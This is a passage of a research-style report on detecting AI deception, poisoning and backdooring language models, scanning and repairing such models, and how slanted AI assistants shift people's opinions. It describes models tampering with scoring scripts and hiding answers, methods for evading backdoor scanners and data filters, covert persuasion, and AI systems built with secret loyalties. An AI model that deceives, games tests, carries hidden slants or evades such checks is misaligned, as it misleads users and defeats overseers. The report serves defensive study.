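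| Dataset | True question | Measurements | How they can all mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program runs? | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Decoys and altered readouts imitate a diamond |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
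| Text properties | Did a text meet a condition that triggers three changes? | Signs of the three changes in the rewritten text | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
| Function correctness | Does a program do its job? | Test results | A wrong program happens to pass |

In one item from the first dataset, a "protector" puts a rock as hard as a diamond into a simulated vault. The protector also changes the vault to always report a diamond's shine and list a diamond among its contents. A "robber" then removes the real diamond. All three measurements are positive, but the vault contains only the rock.

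Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. A detector can train on all the measurements, but not on the true answers for the untrusted part. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, which random guessing would do half the time.

The simplest detectors were language models that the researchers trained to predict the measurements, using either the trusted items alone or all the items. Most of the others used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. One probe learned to recognise items whose measurements disagreed. This often happens when a theft is botched, for instance when a decoy has the right hardness but not the right shine. The researchers hoped the probe would learn the internal signs of tampering from botched thefts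 and recognise them in successful ones, where all the measurements agree. Other probes flagged items unlike the trusted ones, or ignored the part of the model's activity that only predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

The results were mixed:

- On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple detectors. The paper contradicts itself on whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers.
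- On the stories, the probe for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while a detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. Some of the simple detectors did worse than guessing.
- On text properties, the same probe again beat the simple detectors but fell short of the one trained on the true answers.
- On function correctness, no technique did much better than the simple detectors. The model also had trouble predicting the test results themselves, so it may have had little knowledge for a probe to find.

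The researchers created the misleading cases themselves, without training a model to tamper, and used models with at most about seven billion parameters. The experiment shows that a model's internal activity sometimes reveals facts missing from the measurements, but not that a probe would work on a powerful system that had learned to tamper during its own training.

Dingeto (2026) recovered hidden answers from language models that deliberately gave wrong ones. His paper, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded their internal values for each option. He calculated the average difference between the values for the right option and the wrong ones, using questions that a model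 answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything. He then used that difference to find the option the model recognised on questions where it was hiding the answer.

Across eight models told to give wrong answers, the method found the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models really couldn't answer, its accuracy was 28% to 40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Dingeto also tested whether the models use this signal when they choose an answer. Adding it to a wrong option made one model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random signals. When developers had used a technique called unlearning to remove the knowledge from a model, the method's accuracy fell to about its level on questions the model had never been able to answer.

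This method is promising for checking whether a model is deliberately failing an exam, but Dingeto says that a model trained to hide the signal can defeat it. For multiple-choice questions, the version that raises an alarm without knowing the right answer needs a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal anything. Such a copy may not exist if the concealment developed during the original training. The method also detects what a model believes, which may be false. Slocum and colleagues found that some implanted falsehoods were represented inside a model much like true statements, so a successfully poisoned model could pass a lie detector test while misinforming its users.

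### How to test a lie detector

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field doesn't have enough such examples. They are most concerned about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

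Many apparent examples of deliberate deception have simpler explanations. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to use more critical language when summarising disfavoured applicants. It may have been concealing its bias on purpose, or it may have acquired a habit that the monitor happened not to penalise. A deception detector that did not flag the model would be wrong in the first case and arguably right in the second.

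Instructions can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. A model told to play a deceptive character may be following instructions without aiming to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest in that context. The first problem applies to the main result in Dingeto's paper, where the models hid their answers because he had told them to. The method found knowledge that the models had not reported, but this doesn't show that it would detect a model that deceives people for reasons of its own.

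Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, without establishing the model's intent, but they would still have to know what the model believes. They could rely on the reasoning that models write out before answering, which works for current models but may not work for later ones. They could also train models to deceive, collect examples of deception from ordinary use, or hope that a detector that works on simple lies will also work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think all of these would help but none would be enough.

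Tampering with a test is easier to label than deception because a researcher can establish that a model changed a scoring script without knowing what the model believed or wanted. Atinafu and Cohen identified tampering by checking whether the script had changed and comparing the reported score with the true one. A developer can collect reliable examples in the same way, as long as the model can't edit the original script or the log of changes.

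## How can a poisoned dataset or model be detected and repaired?

Developers can keep out a lot of crude poison by controlling where their training data comes from, and scanners can find some backdoors in a finished model. Both methods work poorly against a slant that needs no trigger, which is what someone trying to change beliefs would probably choose. Developers can sometimes repair a poisoned model without training a new one, but they can't easily tell whether the repair worked if they don't know what the poison did.

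### Before training: where the data came from

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* calls having experts screen a training set "impractical and prohibitively expensive". Developers can rely instead on provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it, and on rules that accept or reject text by its source. Each rule assumes something about the attacker:

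| Rule | What the developer does | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Check fingerprints | Rejects any file that has changed since the dataset's makers saw it | He arrived after they did |
| Block sources | Leaves out sites known for false material | He keeps using the same sites |
| Separate comments | Removes text that visitors add to a page, or gives it less weight | He can't write the article itself |
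| Compare snapshots | Keeps only text that is still there in a later copy of the page | Someone will delete his text in the meantime |

An attacker who gets past one rule may fail another. If a vandal edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, comparing it with a copy taken a week later will usually reveal the edit, because volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. The Pravda network owns its pages and has no reason to delete them, so comparing snapshots won't catch it, but blocking its sites works, at least until it opens new ones or people repeat its stories on Reddit.

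The rules also discard good data, just as fingerprint checks reject a picture that someone has only resized. Dropping comments seems to discard less, since few pages have any, but the developer's software has to distinguish a comment from the article above it.

A crawler may collect text that visitors to a web page can't see. Researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone showed that someone could hide fake medical articles in a page's code. One of their examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A developer could look for hidden text by comparing what a browser displays with what the extraction program saves.

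### Training data that looks harmless

Even a developer who read every example might miss the poison. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. A model trained on strings of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls developed the same preference. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to be of limited use to an attacker.

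In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) largely removed that limit. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target, or in which another model detected even slight favour towards it. The remaining examples looked like lessons in brevity, such as a request to convert 15°C to Fahrenheit with the answer "59°".

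Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. The researchers tested them with 50 variations on "Name your favourite...". In one set of tests on three more models, the attack succeeded on 6% to 96% of questions, depending on the model and the target. The success rate was zero for models trained on clean answers.

None of the 11 data-level defences the researchers tried reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told a model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. It deleted a party checklist that included "bin liners", a British phrase, but the slant remained. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't remove it either. A classifier trained on known poisoned examples identified which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

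The attack needs a large share of the data. In most of the experiments, the attacker supplied every answer in the dataset. When the researchers mixed poisoned answers with clean ones, 2,000 poisoned answers in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so the proportion mattered more than the count. Souly and colleagues found that the count mattered more for backdoors in pretraining. Someone leaving comments on web pages could not supply 40% of a company's instruction data, but a firm that sells machine-written training examples might.

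A developer buying such data should therefore ask which model wrote it and under what instructions, because the text may hold no visible clue. Data attribution, which traces a finished model's behaviour back to individual training examples, can't reliably solve the problem either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026).

### During training: removing what doesn't fit

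An older approach is to remove outliers, examples that look unlike the rest, and train on what remains. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates an upper limit on the damage an attacker could still do by adding examples. The limit covers every attack of this kind, whereas testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a more damaging one invented later.

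They studied simple classifiers, such as one that tells a handwritten 1 from a 7. Their filter discards any example too far from the average of its class. The attacker knows the filter and all the clean data, and may add poisoned examples equal to a share *ε* of the *n* clean ones. The classifier's loss, a measure of how badly it fits the examples, then cannot exceed

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

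Here *θ* is a possible classifier, *L* is its total loss on the clean data *D*<sub>c</sub>, and *ℓ* is its loss on one example. *F* is the set of examples that the filter accepts. The second term represents the worst case, in which the attacker puts all his examples at the most damaging point the filter accepts. If some classifier has a low loss on both the clean data and that point, the attacker can't do much harm.

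When the number of poisoned examples was 30% of the number of clean ones, the calculated maximum error was 7% on the digits and 10% on a set of dog and fish photographs. No attack the researchers tried pushed the error above 4%. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that results on the training data carry over to new data and that the filter doesn't remove too many important clean examples.

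It also assumes that the filter uses the true average of each class, but a real developer has to calculate that average from data that may include the poison. Suppose ten genuine examples sit at 0 and the filter accepts anything within 3 of the average. If an attacker adds five examples at 3, the average moves to 1 and the filter accepts values up to 4. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker shift the averages like this, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%. Both image datasets were still safe with poison at 5% or less.

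Robust estimation is meant to solve this by using averages that a minority of bad examples can't shift much. In the small example, the median stays at 0. The task is harder when each example has thousands of features, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) cites methods that work under fairly mild assumptions. It also warns that a defence that relies on trusted data is particularly vulnerable if an attacker corrupts that data.

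Text was much harder to protect than pictures, even with the true averages. Adding 3% poison to a collection of 25,000 film reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker had many ways to build a harmful review that looked normal.

The guarantee doesn't extend to language models because it requires a convex loss, one whose graph has a single valley, so that training always finds the best fit. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and an attacker might steer training into a bad one. The guarantee also limits only the total error, so a model that was wrong about one vaccine and right about everything else would easily stay within that limit.

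### Scanning a finished model for a trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually receives its parameters without its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make a poisoned model repeat fragments of the training text that created the backdoor. It then picks out phrases from these fragments and tests whether each one acts like a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output far more predictable.

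The search is easier because a backdoor rarely needs its exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of the trigger phrase often works, and sometimes a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also set off a backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of such models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure computer code, whose wording varies.

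The scanner relies on the attacker having used a fixed phrase and the model having memorised it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that was activated by any prompt showing an obsession with Harry Potter. The paper sampled 512 texts from the poisoned model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a book title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the premise behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps can test only the phrases that the first step finds.

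*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The trigger makes some models answer harmful requests or label them safe, and makes others respond in a negative tone. The defender has the model's parameters and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know for certain whether anyone poisoned it.

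The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three more sophisticated methods, which search for a trigger by gradually improving a string of text, never found it.

But the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. The result shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger when it is among the candidates he tests, but it is weaker evidence that he would find one himself. A list of 24,000 tokens covers many single-word triggers, but covering every pair of those tokens would take 576 million entries, and longer phrases are too numerous to list.

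False alarms were common in models that were easy to jailbreak, meaning that many prompts could get round their restrictions. In one poisoned model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list was no evidence that the method had identified it. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false candidates by measuring how strongly each one suppressed the parts of the model involved in refusing. However, the cut-off for this measure is 0.70 in the paper's methods and 0.80 in its results, so the researchers may have adjusted it after seeing the data.

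An attacker who knows about a scanner can also prepare for it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that part of the trigger could be identified using a statistic calculated from the model's parameters, without running the model. When the attacker changed only parts of the model that the scan didn't read and disguised the resulting gap in the parts it did read, the scan didn't find the trigger in any of 16 models. In the eight models where the attacker filled the gap with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

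In the *ToxScreen* attack closest to ordinary influence, the researchers trained models to speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no trigger phrase. In the strongest version for each model size, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. Defenders can't find such a slant by searching through tokens unless they already suspect its target, and the same would be true of a false belief about a medicine or an election.

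### Testing what the model answers

If there is no trigger to find, a tester has to ask the model questions. Alber and colleagues showed in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study that this method can fail badly. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, by replacing some of its text with AI-written medical misinformation. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that corrupting 0.001% of the training tokens increased harmful completions by 4.8%.

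In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues probably used about that many for each of their false comparisons, so the two results are fairly consistent.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored about the same as before on three benchmarks.

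Medical benchmarks can miss poisoning partly because they resemble licensing exams, with multiple-choice questions from across medicine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions concern the poisoned subjects and the model now gets ten more of them wrong. Its score falls by one percentage point, which is less than the test's normal sampling error. Harm may also appear only when the model writes freely, since a model can choose the right option from a list and still give bad advice unprompted. Tian and Rizoiu's models similarly gave right answers and led to wrong choices.

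A tester could instead ask for written advice on particular treatments and have doctors grade it. This works only if the tester can guess which subjects the attacker chose. General tests occasionally give a hint of poisoning. In *ToxScreen*, some poisoned models' scores on a test of truthfulness differed by up to 10% from those of matching clean models. But the defender in that study has no clean copy to compare with, so he wouldn't know the score was unusual.

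Draganov and colleagues questioned the suspect model more aggressively, using one language model to ask the questions and another to judge the transcript. They also had the suspect model complete sentences that began with phrases such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes detected the attack even though filtering the data had failed, but they did worse when the slant appeared only after a password.

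### Checking each answer

A hospital could also leave the poisoned model unchanged and check its answers. Alber and colleagues built a check that uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their program finds the medical terms in an answer and looks up the phrases that connect them in the graph. The check works with any language model and runs on ordinary consumer hardware. It doesn't depend on how a falsehood got into the model, so it can also catch errors that nobody planted.

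Artsi and colleagues report that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content and that 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The second figure depends heavily on how much of the test content was harmful. If half of the test passages were harmful, the program must also have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a hospital used it on 10,000 answers of which 100 were harmful, it would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag nearly 2,100 others. About 96% of the warnings would be mistaken, and doctors who noticed this would soon stop reading them.

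The check assumes that the attacker can't alter the graph, and that what he wants people to believe contradicts it. A true statement about a new treatment could look suspicious if the treatment is missing from the graph. An answer whose facts are all accurate might pass even if it leaves out a drug's main side effect.

Checking the user's prompt for hidden triggers has worked less well. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several commonly used prompt scanners on triggers for models that handle both text and images. One scanner, designed to detect gibberish, caught 70% of the triggers that replaced letters with lookalike characters. Triggers made by inserting words almost always went undetected. Some of the scanners look for attempts to give the model new instructions, which an ordinary trigger word doesn't resemble.

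### Does repair require a new model?

Training a new model from scratch on clean data removes the poison, but the developer has to know which data to leave out. Retraining on the same dataset would poison the new model too, and *Phantom Transfer* suggests that filtering the dataset may not help. The developer would then have to drop the whole suspect source.

There is good evidence that ordinary further training can fail to repair a poisoned model. Microsoft notes that Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods on backdoored models and couldn't remove the backdoors. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning and changes to the prompt also failed to repair Alber and colleagues' medical models.

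Other experiments contradict the claim that only complete retraining works. Instruction tuning removed most of the slant that Graf and colleagues had planted, and the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened as Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors in the tested models without anyone knowing the trigger. In this method, developers disturb a model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance.

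Because the method can provoke the hidden behaviour, it may succeed where ordinary safety training fails. If no prompt in safety training contains the trigger, the model never misbehaves and there is nothing to correct. Two other proposals also try to work without knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with one the defender planted, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether unlearning known triggers can help remove unknown ones.

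Developers can also try removing the damaged parts of a model. Hughes and colleagues tried this method, called pruning, hoping that a backdoor occupies a smaller part of the network than general knowledge does. When they removed half of the attention heads, which help a model relate words to one another, the backdoor that made models answer harmful requests succeeded 10% of the time instead of 21%. But the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, which is a large loss for only halving the backdoor's success rate.

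Pruning was even less effective against slanted answers. Removing half of the components cut negative responses from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered the score on the knowledge test from 58% to about 44%. Models with 90% of their components removed did no better than guessing on the knowledge test and gave negative answers 61% to 81% of the time.

The obvious way to repair a false fact is to train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments suggest that this can restore both the model's answers and its choices reasonably well if the original training data also contained the truth, but can badly damage its choices if it didn't. A developer who checked only whether the model named the right capital would have missed this damage.

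Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so they could return to the last copy made before the poisoned data was introduced and continue without the suspect data. This is often better than patching the model or starting again, because it takes less computation than complete retraining and avoids having to remove what the model has already learned from the poison. It works only if the developer recorded when each source entered training, and it saves little if the poison was there from the start.

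## How far could corrupted evidence move the beliefs of people who decide?

In experiments, AI assistants with a hidden slant have changed people's opinions and choices within minutes, and people who noticed the slant were swayed about as much as those who didn't. But the researchers had complete control of the assistants, so the results are better evidence of what a dishonest developer or official could do than of what an outsider could do by planting web pages. In the longest follow-up so far, only about a seventh of the effect of one conversation with a persuasive AI remained after five to ten months. Corrupted evidence would be most dangerous among officials who no longer check it against independent sources, which is also the hardest case to test.

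### What a slanted assistant does to its users

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3.5. For some, hidden instructions made it answer like a liberal or a conservative. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it.

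On average, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved 8.4 percentage points of the budget out of education and welfare, and Republicans who used the liberal one moved 8.4 points into them. The evidence for individual items is weaker, because in each of these groups only two of the four changes differed significantly from those made by people with a neutral chatbot.

Participants also gave their opinions on obscure political subjects before and after asking the chatbot about them. The conservative chatbot lowered both parties' support for policies that liberals usually favour. The liberal chatbot didn't raise support for these policies any more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in a liberal direction.

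The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society. A fact-checker might find nothing false in such answers. About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the slant. They measured opinions only right after the conversation.

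Slanted information can change attitudes even without a conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Summaries that stressed benefits and summaries that stressed harms each moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only those that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Those that stressed benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue. Issues that people know little about are often data voids, where falsehoods are also easiest to plant.

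Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that in two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants were unaware of the change in their attitudes, and that explaining the bias before or after the task didn't reduce that change.

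People may defer to a machine about what they see, as well as about politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

In the experiments on political and social opinions, researchers deliberately built in the slant. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes closer to testing a political slant that a model acquires in training. People talked aloud with a model about feminism, and their opinions moved towards the view that it had not gone far enough, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. When the researchers told the model to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged more and persuaded less. The paper suggests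 that the model's training gave it a preference. However, discussing feminism might move some people in that direction whatever the model's leanings.

### Why persuasion is not evidence of poisoning

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used models that researchers had told to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and then rate their agreement again. The AI moved agreement about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The figure for elite debaters, including four world champions, was 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

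The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. This matters for corrupted evidence because it suggests that readers will not filter out the falsehoods in a fluent answer.

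In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI got people to give 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect can still matter. The charity kept the first donations, and a minister could sign an order because of a briefing they no longer believe a year later.

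Results like these don't prove that propagandists can influence people by feeding falsehoods to chatbots, though some commentators treat them as proof. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, the former CIA officer Anthony Vinci describes the Pravda network and several other foreign operations, then writes "It works" and cites a study in which AI dialogue was about four times as persuasive as political advertisements. That study is evidence that a model instructed to persuade people can do so, but not that someone can make a model argue for them by flooding the web with articles.

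A propagandist who plants web pages cannot choose the model, its aim or its method of persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues could. The planted text has to reach the model, the model has to repeat it, and a user has to ask about the subject, usually in a short question rather than a long debate. The 13-point effect might occur only at the end of this process, and only if the model argued as hard for the falsehood as it did in the experiment.

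### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about that year's elections. Of that 8%, 71% used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions about how to vote. That 40% is about 3% of all adults.

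Another American survey, by the National Conference on Citizenship and researchers from the Carter Center, got a much higher figure. According to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, 40% had used AI for at least one election task. The share who had used chatbots to learn about candidates rose from 14% to 25% in two weeks. A jump that large in so short a time may be partly due to who answered or how they understood the questions.

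The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year in the Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reports no rise in the UK or the US. But many more people see AI answers without going to a chatbot. According to a figure cited in Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), 60% of Americans say they read the AI summaries in search results.

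Planted pages probably have little effect on average opinion, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all of Pew's 8% asked a chatbot about the same planted story, and 5% of the answers supported it, as in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. If each of those answers moved its reader by 13 points, average opinion among all adults would move by 0.05 points on the 100-point scale. With NewsGuard's disputed figure of 33%, it would move by about 0.3 points. Both estimates are generous, since most users would never ask about that story and few would discuss it for 14 minutes.

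Averages are a poor guide to the danger when one person makes the decision. A single false answer can influence the choice of a vaccine supplier if it reaches the official responsible, even if millions of other people never see it. There seem to be no comparable figures on how often ministers, judges or military planners rely on chatbots. Fisher and colleagues mention AI in Chinese foreign policy, American legislative drafting and South Africa's parliament, but their source dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The Pentagon has adopted commercial models, so its staff can use them, but that doesn't show how much they trust them.

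### The case for grave effects

The argument that corrupted evidence could do grave harm combines several separate premises:

- Planting false material is cheap.
- Many people consult the same few models, so one falsehood could mislead all of them.
- The resulting errors can persist for a long time without anyone noticing.
- AI systems are replacing the independent checks that would have exposed those errors.
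- An insider could slant a system that a whole government uses.

The argument doesn't depend on all five. For example, an insider who controls the system doesn't need cheap web pages, and an error that nobody planted could still spread through a government whose departments all consult the same model.

### What an outsider can control

Publishing a false page costs almost nothing, and Guerra and colleagues got invented claims into chatbots' answers using one page per claim. Getting a claim into a finished model is much harder, because an outsider can't control which pages a crawler saves or which pass the filters. Instruction tuning also removed most of the slant that Graf and colleagues had planted. People who expect grave effects can reply that those models were tiny and that poison should work better on subjects with less competing text. They may be right, but there appears to be no published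 experiment of this kind on a leading commercial model.

Those who expect limited effects also point out that false answers cluster on obscure questions. That is reassuring about well-known facts, but people often turn to a chatbot because they can find little information elsewhere. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used chatbots for races further down the ballot, which get less news coverage. An official might do the same when assessing a small foreign company.

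A model doesn't have to fill such a gap with whatever it finds, though. When one of NPR's voters, in West Virginia, asked ChatGPT about immigration, it replied that a Senate candidate had published less detailed material on the subject, so it had avoided assigning her a generic party position. If models did this consistently, a lack of reliable sources would leave users uninformed rather than misled.

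Ordinary mistakes may also mislead more voters than planted ones do, and a wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting even if nobody planted it. Mundo Now reports that chatbots in a Brennan Center test rejected conspiracy theories about elections even when the researchers pressed them, but 32.5% of the answers contained at least one factual error.

Attackers have other ways to influence people, some of them well tried. The Council on Foreign Relations lists several that Russia has used in American elections. In 2016 Russia placed articles in real news sites under a false identity, in 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it channelled money to popular influencers. A propagandist with a limited budget might well prefer a known audience to an uncertain effect on a chatbot, but he may be able to get both. The makers of the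 Talarico video reached hundreds of thousands of people on social media, and chatbots then repeated the claim at no extra cost.

### An insider needs no poisoned web pages

Someone inside an AI company or a government can avoid most of these obstacles. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would appear to serve the public while advancing a small group's interests. Davidson and colleagues regard the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, especially those who have replaced their employees with AI systems that obey only them. A chief executive could order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors.

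An insider with smaller ambitions than a coup could slant the briefings that a shared assistant writes for every department. The experiments on slanted assistants are much more relevant here than to planted web pages, because Fisher and colleagues slanted their models as such an insider would, by adding hidden instructions to an ordinary model. A supplier of training data might also be able to slant the assistant, since the slants that Draganov and colleagues planted in training data survived every attempt to filter them out.

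Outsiders may have little chance of detecting a slant in an AI system that only officials can use. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI companies aren't well placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access or the skill to police them. As AI replaces staff, fewer people remain who might refuse an unlawful order or notice that the briefings have changed.

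A slant is easier to expose in an openly available model. Vinci mentions that Reporters Without Borders found the Chinese model Qwen calling internment camps for Uyghurs "education and vocational training centers". The organisation could recognise this as propaganda because it could question the model and check its answers against independent reporting. A careful insider would choose a slant that no public record would contradict, such as a mild preference for one arms supplier. No government-wide case of this kind seems to have come to light, but a successful attempt could have gone unnoticed.

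### The missile attack that never happened

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers discovered the mistake.

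The early-warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Because other command centres received data directly from these sensors, officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Within six minutes, officials had concluded that there was no attack. Fighter planes and the government's airborne command post had already taken off, but nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

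This incident gives some support to the view that corrupted evidence has limited effects. False data reached a command whose warnings could have started a nuclear war, and the staff had only minutes to decide, but they still compared the display with its sources. Brown thought the warning system had proved itself, though he was defending a system he was responsible for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* is less reassuring. It quotes a State Department adviser, Marshal Shulman, who said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him, and it warns that a similar error might eventually come at a worse moment. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown himself told Carter to be prepared for another false alert, but expected human safeguards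 to prevent a crisis.

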